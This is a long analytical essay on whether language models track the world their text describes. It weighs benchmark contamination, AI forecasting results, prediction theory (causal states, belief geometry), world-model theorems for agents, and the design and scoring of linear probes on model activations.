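If a benchmark's questions and answers are in the training text, a model can score well by repeating memorized answers, which is accommodation rather than prediction. The benchmark can lose its novelty even if no answers leak. Developers who compare twenty versions of a model on it and keep the best have used it to choose the model, so the winner's score is partly a result of the selection.

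Fresh questions can show how much memorization contributes. Suppose a model has memorized a share c of a benchmark's questions and gets a share a of the others right by its own ability. Its score is then

c + (1 − c)a.

With c = 0.5 and a = 0.6, the score is 0.8. On fresh questions of the same difficulty, it would be 0.6. These two scores are enough to work out that c = (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This works only if the difficulty is the same, because harder fresh questions will lower the score even for a model that has memorized nothing.

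A middling score on new questions does not by itself show that a model's other scores come from memory. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model scored 6 out of 10 in June 2026 on First Proof, a set of previously unseen mathematical problems. Because the problems were new, the model could not have earned those six points by memorizing the answers. To find out whether memory inflates its scores on published problems, one would need to compare this score with its score on a published set that is equally hard.

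Researchers can also alter old questions, for example by changing the numbers in an arithmetic problem. A model that has memorized the original answer will tend to repeat it. Alterations can also expose shortcuts that don't depend on leaked questions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes work by Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute on puzzles that test reasoning by visual analogy. Models could do extremely well on these puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. A shortcut like this may work on every new puzzle of the same design, so researchers would expose it by changing the feature it depends on, not by writing more puzzles like the originals.

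### Successes that contamination cannot explain

The cleanest way to avoid contamination is to ask about things that have not happened yet. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments in which AI systems, or "bots", and professional forecasters give probabilities for future events. Typical questions in the spring 2026 season were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. The professionals' forecasts were hidden from the bots. For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the bots' score against the professionals is

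100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability),

so a negative score means that the professionals did better.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a single question, that is the difference between giving the actual outcome 60 percent and giving it 59.8 percent. The result is a statistical tie, since a gap at least this large would occur about 93 percent of the time if the teams were equally good. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots were 20 points behind, which on a single question corresponds to the bots giving the actual outcome 49 percent and the professionals giving it 60 percent. Individual professionals still have an edge, since four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer 2026 season.

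Contamination cannot explain the bots' performance, because the answers did not exist when the bots made their forecasts. The selection of lucky bots cannot explain it either, because Metaculus picks the bot team by its results on questions that the professionals do not answer, and then compares the two teams on other questions. If the leading bots owed their rank to luck, they should have fallen back to the average on those other questions. In the summer season, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, so the top ten kept most of their advantage over the full field.

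We can check forecasts against events, so the argument does not need the extra premise that leads from text to the world. But it is less clear what the success is evidence about. The bots search the web and use other tools, and many combine several language models, so their success also depends on search engines, news reports and the journalists who wrote them. It is hard to tell how much the search contributes. In spring, Metaculus ran eleven bots with the same language model, DeepSeek-R1, and different search arrangements, including no search at all. The differences in their results were small enough to be noise. Some questions may also need little understanding. About two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in spring turned out "no", so a bot can gain something by betting on the status quo, and a forecast of next month's petrol price can start from this month's. Skilled professionals know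 these methods too, so a bot needs more than them to tie with the professionals.

A system could also forecast well by copying. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concerns a different benchmark, on which some questions come with the current price in a prediction market, where people bet on the outcome. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that top systems may be repackaging these prices, and points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the objection is fair. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had done better than the price it was given. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none demonstrably had. Without it, about 26 forecasters would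 seem to beat the market by luck at the usual 5 percent level.

Human superforecasters would fail the same standard, since their median forecast did not demonstrably beat the market either, yet nobody concludes that they know nothing about the world. Failing to beat the market is therefore weak evidence of copying. But a copied forecast can still be novel, and its success would then be evidence that the people in the market represent the world. The no-miracles inference therefore requires both that the success is novel and that the accuracy does not come from somebody else's forecast.

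Language models have had some successes in mathematics that they could not have copied whole, because no training text contained the results. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions later results, including formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

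Selection can still explain part of a success if a system produces many attempts and a proof checker discards the bad ones. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being correct, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63 percent chance of including a correct one. The success would still need an explanation, for the reason Leplin gave. A random string of symbols is almost never a proof of a famous conjecture, so a system that is right once in 1,000 attempts already has some remarkable ability.

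The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati proposes that this ability is "approximate retrieval", somewhere between matching patterns and reasoning. On this view, the model assembles an answer from the many examples of written reasoning in its training data. This may well describe part of what happens, but if retrieval can combine known steps into a proof that no mathematician had found, it is not an alternative to the claim that the model has captured mathematical structure. The reasoning text that a model writes before its answer is weak evidence for either explanation, because Kambhampati's lab found that replacing correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text did not make a model worse at one formal task.

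The no-miracles inference is therefore well supported for mathematics. The successes are novel, a proof checker tests them against the mathematics itself, and no one has plausibly explained how models could achieve them by capturing only the wording of mathematical texts. This support does not extend to physical things such as cats and cities, because a model could be excellent at proofs without representing where anything is.

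### Consistency on easy questions

Models that produce new mathematics still make mistakes on questions that most people find easy. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 such questions, some with images, in families of four closely related variants. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They tested 18 models without tools, and the five best answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Those five averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

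The questions were new, so this drop does not measure contamination. It also doesn't have to mean that the models rely on shortcuts, because a stricter standard lowers the score of anyone who makes occasional mistakes. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time (0.97⁴). Evidence of a shortcut would be mistakes that cluster on the variants where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

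The consistency results show that the choice of which tries to count can hide large differences between models. If one correct answer in several tries counts as success, nearly all the models look perfect. The least consistent model solved almost every family by this standard, but it solved fewer than a fifth of them consistently. Someone who saw only its best tries would think it was about as good as the leading models.

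The no-miracles argument should first describe the success more accurately. Saying that the model can count the mugs suggests that it always succeeds, so the argument should start from the fact that it only usually counts them correctly. This success still needs explaining, because a model that answers 86 percent of the families consistently is not guessing, but the explanation also has to cover the failures. The model might have an accurate representation that it does not always use, or it might use several rules of thumb that together cover most variants. Single-try accuracy fits both explanations about equally well.

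These failures are weaker evidence about what models learn from text, because 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Extra reasoning before answering also helped much more with text and symbols than with images. A model that miscounts mugs in a photograph may have misread the picture, regardless of what it has learned about mugs from text.

Kelly and colleagues also selected their questions. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if the failure would strike people as absurd. This makes sense for an exam meant to find weaknesses, but it means that the questions overrepresent what is hard for models, just as publicity overrepresents what they do well. The 86 percent therefore probably understates how reliable the best models are on easy questions in general.

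## Whether accurate prediction requires tracking hidden states

The no-miracles argument depends on the premise that models rarely succeed without a representation, and people who disagree about its conclusion usually disagree about this premise. Mathematics might settle whether the premise is true for some kinds of success. A story has hidden states, such as a cat's location, that affect what comes next even though the latest words do not reveal them. If we could prove that predicting stories well requires tracking these states, we would not have to estimate how often models succeed without tracking them.

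### Lookup tables and compression

No proof of this kind can cover every possible system, because a machine imagined by Ned Block would be an exception. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* starts from the finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. A team of programmers picks out every string that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible, and records these strings on tape. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. After the interrogator's next sentence, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. Block thinks the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it could keep up any conversation for an hour.

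Block's topic was intelligence, but his machine also doesn't represent what the conversation is about. If the interrogator mentions that the cat has moved to the sofa and later asks where the cat is, the machine answers correctly because a programmer wrote that answer in advance. The machine needs a transcript of the conversation to find its place on the tape, but nothing else in it changes when the cat moves. If Block is right, a system can also represent something without being intelligent. He describes a computer that works out what a person would type by simulating every particle in the person's body. He doubts that this computer would be intelligent, though it would represent the person in great detail.

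One objection is that the tape would be too long. Block considers an estimate of 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. *In Support of Behavioral Tests of Intelligence* (2015) defends such tests on the ground that no machine that merely memorizes could pass them. A supporter of the no-miracles argument can accept both claims, because the argument requires only that success without representation be improbable.

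Real models are unlikely to work by lookup. There are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ of them made sense, 10³⁴ would remain, far more than a model with a trillion (10¹²) parameters could store. A model that handles new sequences must therefore compress, using the same parameters for many different inputs.

But a system can compress text without modelling what the text is about. A zip program shortens a document by replacing repeated strings with pointers to earlier occurrences, even if the document is in a language nobody can read. Block suggests shrinking his machine by storing fewer conversations and adding a "bag of tricks" like the one in Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. The program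 looked for keywords in order of rank. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it found "father" and could reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" This one short rule works for many sentences about fathers without recording anything about any of them.

Block thinks tricks like these only postpone the explosion in the number of strings, so they would fail in a long enough conversation. So how much a predictor has to track depends on how accurate it has to be and for how long.

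### What a perfect predictor must distinguish

For perfect prediction, there is an exact answer. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory that James Crutchfield and others developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. Two pasts x and x′ belong to the same causal state if they give every possible future the same probability:

P(future | x) = P(future | x′).

In *Computational Mechanics* (2001), Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that knowing the causal state is enough for optimal prediction, and that any other set of states that predicts equally well must make at least the same distinctions. In *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017), Crutchfield calls the machine made up of the causal states and the transitions between them a system's "unique optimal predictor of minimal size".

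A standard example is the even process, a source of 0s and 1s with two hidden states. In state A, it emits 0 and stays in A with probability 1/2, or emits 1 and moves to B with probability 1/2. In state B, it always emits 1 and returns to A. The 1s between two 0s therefore always come in even numbers, as in 0110011110. A single 1 is not enough to identify the state, because both states can emit it. The state depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If it is odd, the process is in B and the next symbol must be 1; if it is even, the process is in A, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. Every perfect predictor therefore has to distinguish A from B, which are the causal states of the process.

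A predictor that uses only the last 20 symbols can predict perfectly if they include a 0, because it can count the 1s since the last 0. If they are all 1s, it can't tell whether the run is odd or even. This happens at one position in 1,024, because the source produces 20 straight 1s only when ten free choices in a row come out as 1.

The predictor doesn't lose much even there. The source spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B, and 20 straight 1s are equally likely from either starting state, so they leave these odds unchanged. The best prediction is then 1 with probability 2/3, which carries an average loss of 0.918 bits. A predictor that knew the state would lose one bit in A and nothing in B, or 0.667 bits on average. Ignorance of the parity therefore costs about 0.25 bits at one position in 1,024, or about 0.00025 bits per symbol. The unavoidable loss is 0.667 bits per symbol,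 so the predictor is within 0.04 percent of perfection. Every two extra symbols halve the cost:

| Symbols used | Positions where parity is unknown | Extra loss (bits per symbol) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 1 in 32 | 0.0079 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,024 | 0.00025 |
| 40 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.00000024 |

A predictor can therefore be nearly perfectly accurate without tracking the state. The 20-symbol predictor responds to parity in most positions, but it can do so by looking up its prediction in a table with 21 rows, one for each number of 1s since the last 0 and one for the case with no 0. We would expect something that tracks the state to store the parity and switch it whenever another 1 arrives, and no part of the table does this.

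Language models do not predict perfectly, and many facts in a text rarely affect the next token. If a novel mentions in chapter one that the cat is deaf, this may affect only a handful of words in the next hundred pages. A model that lost track of the cat's deafness would have almost the same average loss as one that didn't, so a low average loss is poor evidence that a model tracks such facts.

But if we test the 20-symbol predictor only at positions that follow at least 20 straight 1s, its loss at every position is 0.25 bits above the unavoidable 0.667. A few hundred such positions would distinguish it from a predictor that tracks the parity. So the premise that success is unlikely without tracking can be true when success is measured on cases that depend on the hidden state, even if it is false when success means a low average loss.

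Even a perfect predictor need not represent what produced the symbols. Tossing a coin and writing 11 for heads and 0 for tails also generates the even process. The predictor has to track whether it is in the middle of a pair, but the symbols have the same statistics whether they came from a coin or a machine with two internal states. Similarly, the causal states of text group passages by how they are likely to continue. Two stories that leave the cat on the same sofa belong to different causal states if only one is in rhyme, because they will continue in different words. If the cat's location never affects the rest of the text, it does not affect the causal state.

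### Belief states in trained networks

Since the theory only covers perfect predictors, it takes experiments to find out what trained networks do. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small Transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. These are sources like the even process, which emit symbols as they move between hidden states with fixed probabilities. An ideal observer who knows the rules of such a source, but not its current state, can assign each hidden state a probability. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, whether or not the observer literally believes anything. After a symbol x, the belief state η changes to

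η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator is the total probability of x. For the even process, the observer starts with probabilities of 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. After a 1, they are 1/2 and 1/2. After another 1, they are back at 2/3 and 1/3, and they alternate in this way until a 0 shows that the source is in A.

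With three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty about one state. For a source called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal inside the triangle, so the theory predicts a specific pattern in the network's activations. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 final activations to the ideal observer's belief states, and the map's output reproduced the fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the inputs and applied it to the rest. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

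In Mess3, the arrangement of the next-symbol predictions closely follows that of the belief states, so the network's output could already require most of this information. Shai and colleagues therefore tested a second source, which emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit does not help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. This source has 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol probabilities. The distances between them in the fitted map matched the true distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95, but matched the distances between next-symbol predictions with an R² of only 0.31. The network had kept distinctions that were unnecessary for predicting the next symbol, though they were visible only in the activations of all layers together.

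A recurrent network must track the belief states to predict perfectly, because it passes a single state from step to step and cannot recover information it has dropped. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that this implication is "much less obvious" for a Transformer, which can look at earlier symbols again. They also mention a Transformer with hand-chosen parameters that predicts the same source perfectly, even though a linear map cannot recover the belief states from it. Training therefore tends to produce the geometry, but perfect prediction does not guarantee it. There is also evidence that trained models sometimes keep only the distinctions that prediction needs.

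The sources in these experiments had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. For natural language, a complete belief state would need far more dimensions than the activations have. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), a follow-up by Shai and colleagues, suggests that a model could instead keep a separate belief state for each hidden factor. Ten independent factors with three values each have 59,049 joint states, but ten separate belief states take only 20 numbers. When they trained Transformers on several sources at once, they found separate belief states in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) proposes that a Transformer could compute belief states through a restricted form of belief updating, carried out by attention, the mechanism that draws on earlier positions.

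In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) brought the experiment closer to real language. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea nudged its activations in one of eight directions at every token. The directions were arranged in a ring, and every 20 tokens on average, the current direction changed to one of its two neighbours. The text still looked ordinary. Jerpelea then trained a small Transformer on the text alone and compared its activations with the belief states of an ideal observer who knew exactly how each direction affected the writing.

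A probe recovered these belief states with an R² of 0.49. It identified the current direction 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the ideal observer and about 12.5 percent for random guessing. This is impressive given how little evidence each token provides about the direction. However, another Transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of what the probe recovered therefore came from recognizing traces of each direction in recent words, and only a small part from learning the order of the directions. The two networks did equally well before the first change of direction in each document, where knowing the order could not help.

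Jerpelea's result makes it more plausible that a model trained on real text approximately tracks some hidden variables. But the planted variable was a fact about the writer, more like an author's mood than the location of a cat in the author's story. The result supports the claim that models capture hidden structure in how text is produced, but it doesn't show whether they capture what the text describes.

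In large pretrained models, nobody knows the true hidden states, so researchers can't check the geometry they find against them. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents can arise without encoding any mixture of probabilities. Several internal features that each respond to a different range of one variable, such as how formal a passage is, can fill out the same shape. In that case, the best single feature predicts as well as the position in the triangle does, so researchers can detect the mistake by comparing the two.

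### From predicting to acting

A predictor can ignore a hidden state that rarely affects the next symbol with little loss of accuracy. Ignoring such a state is riskier for an agent that pursues a goal over many steps, since one wrong assumption may ruin the whole plan. Several theorems are meant to show that successful agents must have models of their environments.

The oldest is the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that any regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must have the same structure as the system it controls. As Wentworth explains in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, the proof shows only that an optimal regulator with no unnecessary randomness always does the same thing in the same state of the system. A regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a "model" in this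 sense. The proof also assumes that the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so there is nothing hidden for it to track.

Wentworth adds conditions under which a regulator must build a model. It has to act optimally, receive information in stages, and store as little as possible in between, and the later information must be able to present a wide enough range of decisions. Because any of these decisions could come up, the regulator must keep everything that could matter for any of them. The smallest sufficient summary is the probability of each state of the system given the earlier information, which is called a belief state. A Transformer meets these conditions only in part. It does not act optimally, and it can look back at its context, so it doesn't have to summarize the text as it goes along. But it has too few parameters to store its training text and must summarize it, which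 may put similar pressure on what it learns in general about, say, cats and furniture.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that covers every successful regulator in their framework. An observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment that change consistently with its inputs. But the beliefs may be trivial, and they stress that the beliefs are part of the observer's interpretation rather than a property of the regulator alone. The theorem also covers regulators with no interesting internal structure, so it cannot show that success without representation is unlikely.

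### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a much stronger theorem in *General agents contain world models*. Their world model is an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities (how likely each action is to lead from one state to another), so it includes the rules by which the environment changes. They show how to calculate this estimate from a competent agent's choices alone.

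Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with probability 0.7. We give it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways: the door opens at most r times in the next ten presses, or it opens more than r times. The robot has to commit to one with its first action. If r is 6, a competent robot will choose "more than 6", which has probability 0.65. If r is 7, it will choose "at most 7", which has probability 0.62. An observer who sees only that the robot's choice changes when r goes from 6 to 7 can infer that the door opens about seven times in ten. With more presses, the estimate becomes finer.

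The theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, the agent can get from any state to any other, and it always observes the current state. It also has to be competent. Let n be the largest number of subgoals that a goal can contain. For every goal up to that size, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best chance that any agent could have. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate from the agent's choices, then

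|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 when n is 11 and at most 0.075 when n is 101. For an agent with only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the same bound of 0.075 requires goals with about 900 subgoals. Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent that can handle long tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The guarantee is weaker for rare events. If P is 0.01, δ is still 0.1 and n is 101, the bound is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.

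The result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only pursue goals they must achieve immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even when such an agent performs perfectly, its behavior gives no useful bounds on the transition probabilities. To open a door on the next step, for example, an agent only needs to know which of two buttons is more likely to work, not how likely either is.

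A base language model is closer to the short-sighted agent than to the long-term planner, because training scores its prediction of each token separately. It also takes no actions in the world that its text describes, so the theorem does not apply to that world. The theorem is more relevant to models fine-tuned to work as agents, such as those that write and run code for hours. However, no one has shown that these agents are competent at every goal up to some length, including pointless ones like making a program crash in exactly three runs out of ten, and they rarely observe everything that matters. In a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as they did well on average. This shows that the method can work beyond the cases the theorem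 covers, though only in a very simple environment.

A more basic objection is that we may be able to recover a model from an agent's behaviour even if the agent does not represent that model internally. The theorem applies to any competent agent, however it computes its choices, including one that uses a Block-style lookup table storing the right action for every situation and goal. We could work out from the table that the door opens seven times in ten, although the table lists only actions. Richens and colleagues acknowledge part of this objection. They say the theorem does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, or anything deeper about what it knows.

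They also point out that a network's choices depend on its activations, so the activations must contain the information too. That is true, but the algorithm combines the agent's answers to many separate questions. Each answer could depend on a different set of activations, and no single set would have to contain the probability that the door opens. In this respect, the result is weaker than a successful probe, which finds the information in the activations for a single input. But unlike a probe, the algorithm is the same for every agent and doesn't learn from labelled examples, so no one can object that the algorithm, rather than the agent, learned the map of the environment.

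The size of the table is again the best reason to doubt that real agents work this way. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) points out that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their length, so an agent competent at all of them has to compress. An internal model of the environment is probably the most compact way to get so many decisions right. This is an inference to the best explanation, not part of the proof. Someone who thought that a large collection of rules of thumb would do as well could accept the theorem and reject the inference.

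Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they cannot fully observe. For random choices, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two alternatives always gets at least half the best chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing. For hidden environments, the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent needs to know the probabilities to commit to the more likely alternative, but after that it can wander at random until it has succeeded or failed, without finding out which.

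This guarantee no longer holds if the goals refer only to what the agent observes. Cifuentes notes that an optimal agent then need not know the underlying world. A language model judged only by its text is in a similar position, because the same outputs will succeed in two different worlds if people would write the same things in both. Programming is a more favourable case because a test suite checks what the code does. But it checks only some of the computer's states, so an agent could pass every test without knowing about a fault that none of them can detect.

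## What can be decoded from a model, and how much word statistics explain

Researchers look inside trained models, usually with probes, because theorems about prediction do not settle whether an ordinary language model tracks what its text describes. Gurnee and Tegmark decoded latitudes and longitudes from Llama-2 and presented the result as evidence that language models learn more than "an enormous collection of superficial statistics". But a probe could do fairly well even if the model had learned only such statistics, which weakens this evidence.

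### How to train and score a linear probe

To decode locations, researchers start with a list of places whose coordinates they know. They run each name through the language model and record the activations at the name's last token in one layer. In the largest Llama-2 model, this gives 8,192 numbers for each place, a₁ to a₈₁₉₂. A linear probe predicts the latitude by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

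predicted latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂.

A second set of weights gives the longitude. Training the probe means finding the weights that make the following total as small as possible over a set of training places:

sum of (true latitude − predicted latitude)² + λ × (sum of squared weights).

The language model's parameters stay fixed. The second term penalizes large probe weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training places. Gurnee and Tegmark chose λ by leaving out training places one at a time and checking which value gave the best predictions for them.

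They then scored the probe on places that had played no part in its training:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average latitude).

The largest model's R² for places around the world was 0.91, so the probe's typical error was about 30 percent of the error from always guessing the average (√(1 − 0.91) = 0.3). With an R² of 0.5, it would have been about 71 percent.

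Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes at every layer. The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models generally scored higher. The probes could also decode dates. For the largest model, R² was 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died, 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books, and 0.75 for the dates of newspaper headlines. R² was lowest for places within New York City, at 0.36. A more flexible probe with an extra layer of 256 artificial neurons scored only slightly higher (0.93 instead of 0.91 for places worldwide), so a weighted sum is enough to extract nearly all the location information that these probes could find.

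### When the probe does the work

A probe is itself trained, so it may learn a task that the language model never learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. They propose checking for this with a control task, which a probe can learn only by memorizing.

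In their main example, a probe sorts words into 45 grammatical categories, such as singular noun. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random category instead, so "cat" might always belong to category 17 and "mat" to category 3. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this. Hewitt and Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, an early language model. A linear probe got 97.2 percent on the real task and 71.2 percent on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0. A more flexible probe got 97.3 percent and 92.8 percent, so its selectivity was only 4.5. The flexible probe's result tells us much less about ELMo, because that probe could learn an arbitrary list of categories almost as well as the real ones.

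Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, describes selectivity as a way to tell whether a representation really encodes a property. However, the activations can affect the control score as well as the probe can. Hewitt and Liang found that the same linear probe was more selective on ELMo's second layer than on its first, perhaps because the first layer makes the word easier to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success with random categories comes entirely from the probe. One method in that study got 74 percent on a control task, which would make it the least selective, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite.

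A control is useful only if it accounts for the shortcut researchers are worried about. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted which activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning would help it recover the answer if researchers copied them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each one's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 main probes did better than their controls.

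The main worry about the geography probes is that a complicated probe can itself carry out the computation that researchers hoped to find in the language model. Memorization is a lesser worry, because a probe that had memorized random coordinates for its training places could not locate new ones.

In *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (November 2026), Liu tried to decode the location of every object after each sentence of simple artificial stories, using the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba. In a typical story, Mary picks up a football and walks into the kitchen, and the reader has to infer that the football is now there too. Liu's decoder estimates where each person is and who is holding each object, and it carries these estimates forward from sentence to sentence. It then applies a fixed rule that a held object is wherever its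 holder is, and any other object stays where it was.

The decoder got 98.1 percent of the object locations right. When Liu gave it only the input embeddings of the current sentence, the fixed vectors that the model assigns to tokens before any layer processes them, it got 98.5 percent right. The embeddings of a sentence about Mary walking into the kitchen encode who moved and where, and the decoder can infer the object's location from that. The 98.1 percent accuracy is therefore no evidence that Qwen keeps track of the football.

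A plain linear probe, which had neither the memory nor the rule, got only 42 percent. This does not show that the model loses track of the football, because the probe only read the activations at the end of each sentence. A Transformer can look back at earlier sentences when asked about the football, so it doesn't have to store every object's location at the end of each sentence.

### Floors and ceilings

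Even a simple probe can succeed just because the input contains a strong clue to the answer. About a quarter of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's world data came with a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". A probe can learn roughly where Iowa is from the places in its training data. It can then put a new county in the right area using only activations that show "Iowa" was in the name.

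Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the best score achievable from a restricted description of the input, such as the spelling of a name. The ceiling is the best score achievable from all the information in the input. The probe's position between them is

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For geography, Garg computed the floor by counting the sequences of two to four characters in each name and training a separate model to predict coordinates from these counts. Without any language model, this gave an R² of 0.61 for places around the world. Nobody can measure the ceiling in this case, so Garg set it to 1, the highest possible value. For the largest Llama-2 model,

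U = (0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77.

The probe therefore recovered about three-quarters of what spelling left unexplained. Garg's results for all six of Gurnee and Tegmark's datasets vary widely:

| Property | Floor from spelling (R²) | Probe of the largest Llama-2 (R²) | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, worldwide | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Location, United States | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Location, New York City | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
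| Year of death | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Date of headlines | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that large enough models could eventually form detailed maps of individual cities. The New York scores do not support this, because names with a borough or street number in them contain about as much information about location as the probe found. The worldwide result holds up much better. These values of U are approximate. The ceiling of 1 is probably too high, which makes U too low, but a better method of predicting from spelling would raise the floor and lower U.

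The ceiling matters when researchers compare scores on different data. In an artificial task where Garg could calculate the ceiling and floor exactly, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the data changed, because the new data contained less information about the answer. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. U therefore rose from 0.78 to 0.82, so the lower R² did not mean that the model's representation had got worse.

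Garg also reexamined probes that Marks and Tegmark had trained to distinguish true statements from false ones. For statements about which of two numbers is larger, the wording alone predicted the answer with 97 to 99 percent accuracy. After training on number comparisons, however, the probes classified Spanish–English translations with 97 percent accuracy, while a model trained on the wording of the same comparisons was right only 49 percent of the time, so those probes decode something other than surface wording. But a probe that is accurate on one kind of statement may not be detecting truth. When Marks and Tegmark trained a probe only on statements that one number is larger than another and tested it on statements that one is smaller, it was right 7 percent of the time for one model and 55 percent for a bigger one.

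### Maps from static word embeddings

Word co-occurrence, like spelling, could also explain the geography results. Texts about neighbouring places tend to mention the same languages, currencies, plants and weather, so the words near a place's name indicate where it is. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) measured how much these associations explain by repeating Gurnee and Tegmark's analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based only on the words that occur around it. Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and trained the same kind of linear probe on these averages.

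The probes on averaged word vectors reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the year historical figures died, depending on the embeddings. For Llama-2-7B, the smallest model in its family, Barenholtz's probes reached 0.87 and 0.78. Averaged word vectors can account for a good part of the original result, but probes on the language model do clearly better.

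These scores for static embeddings are no higher than those Garg got from spelling, which were 0.61 for places and 0.60 for year of death. The comparison is rough because the two analyses used different prediction methods. But it suggests that even a probe of word vectors may succeed partly because of clues in the names, such as "Iowa", rather than geographic information in the vectors.

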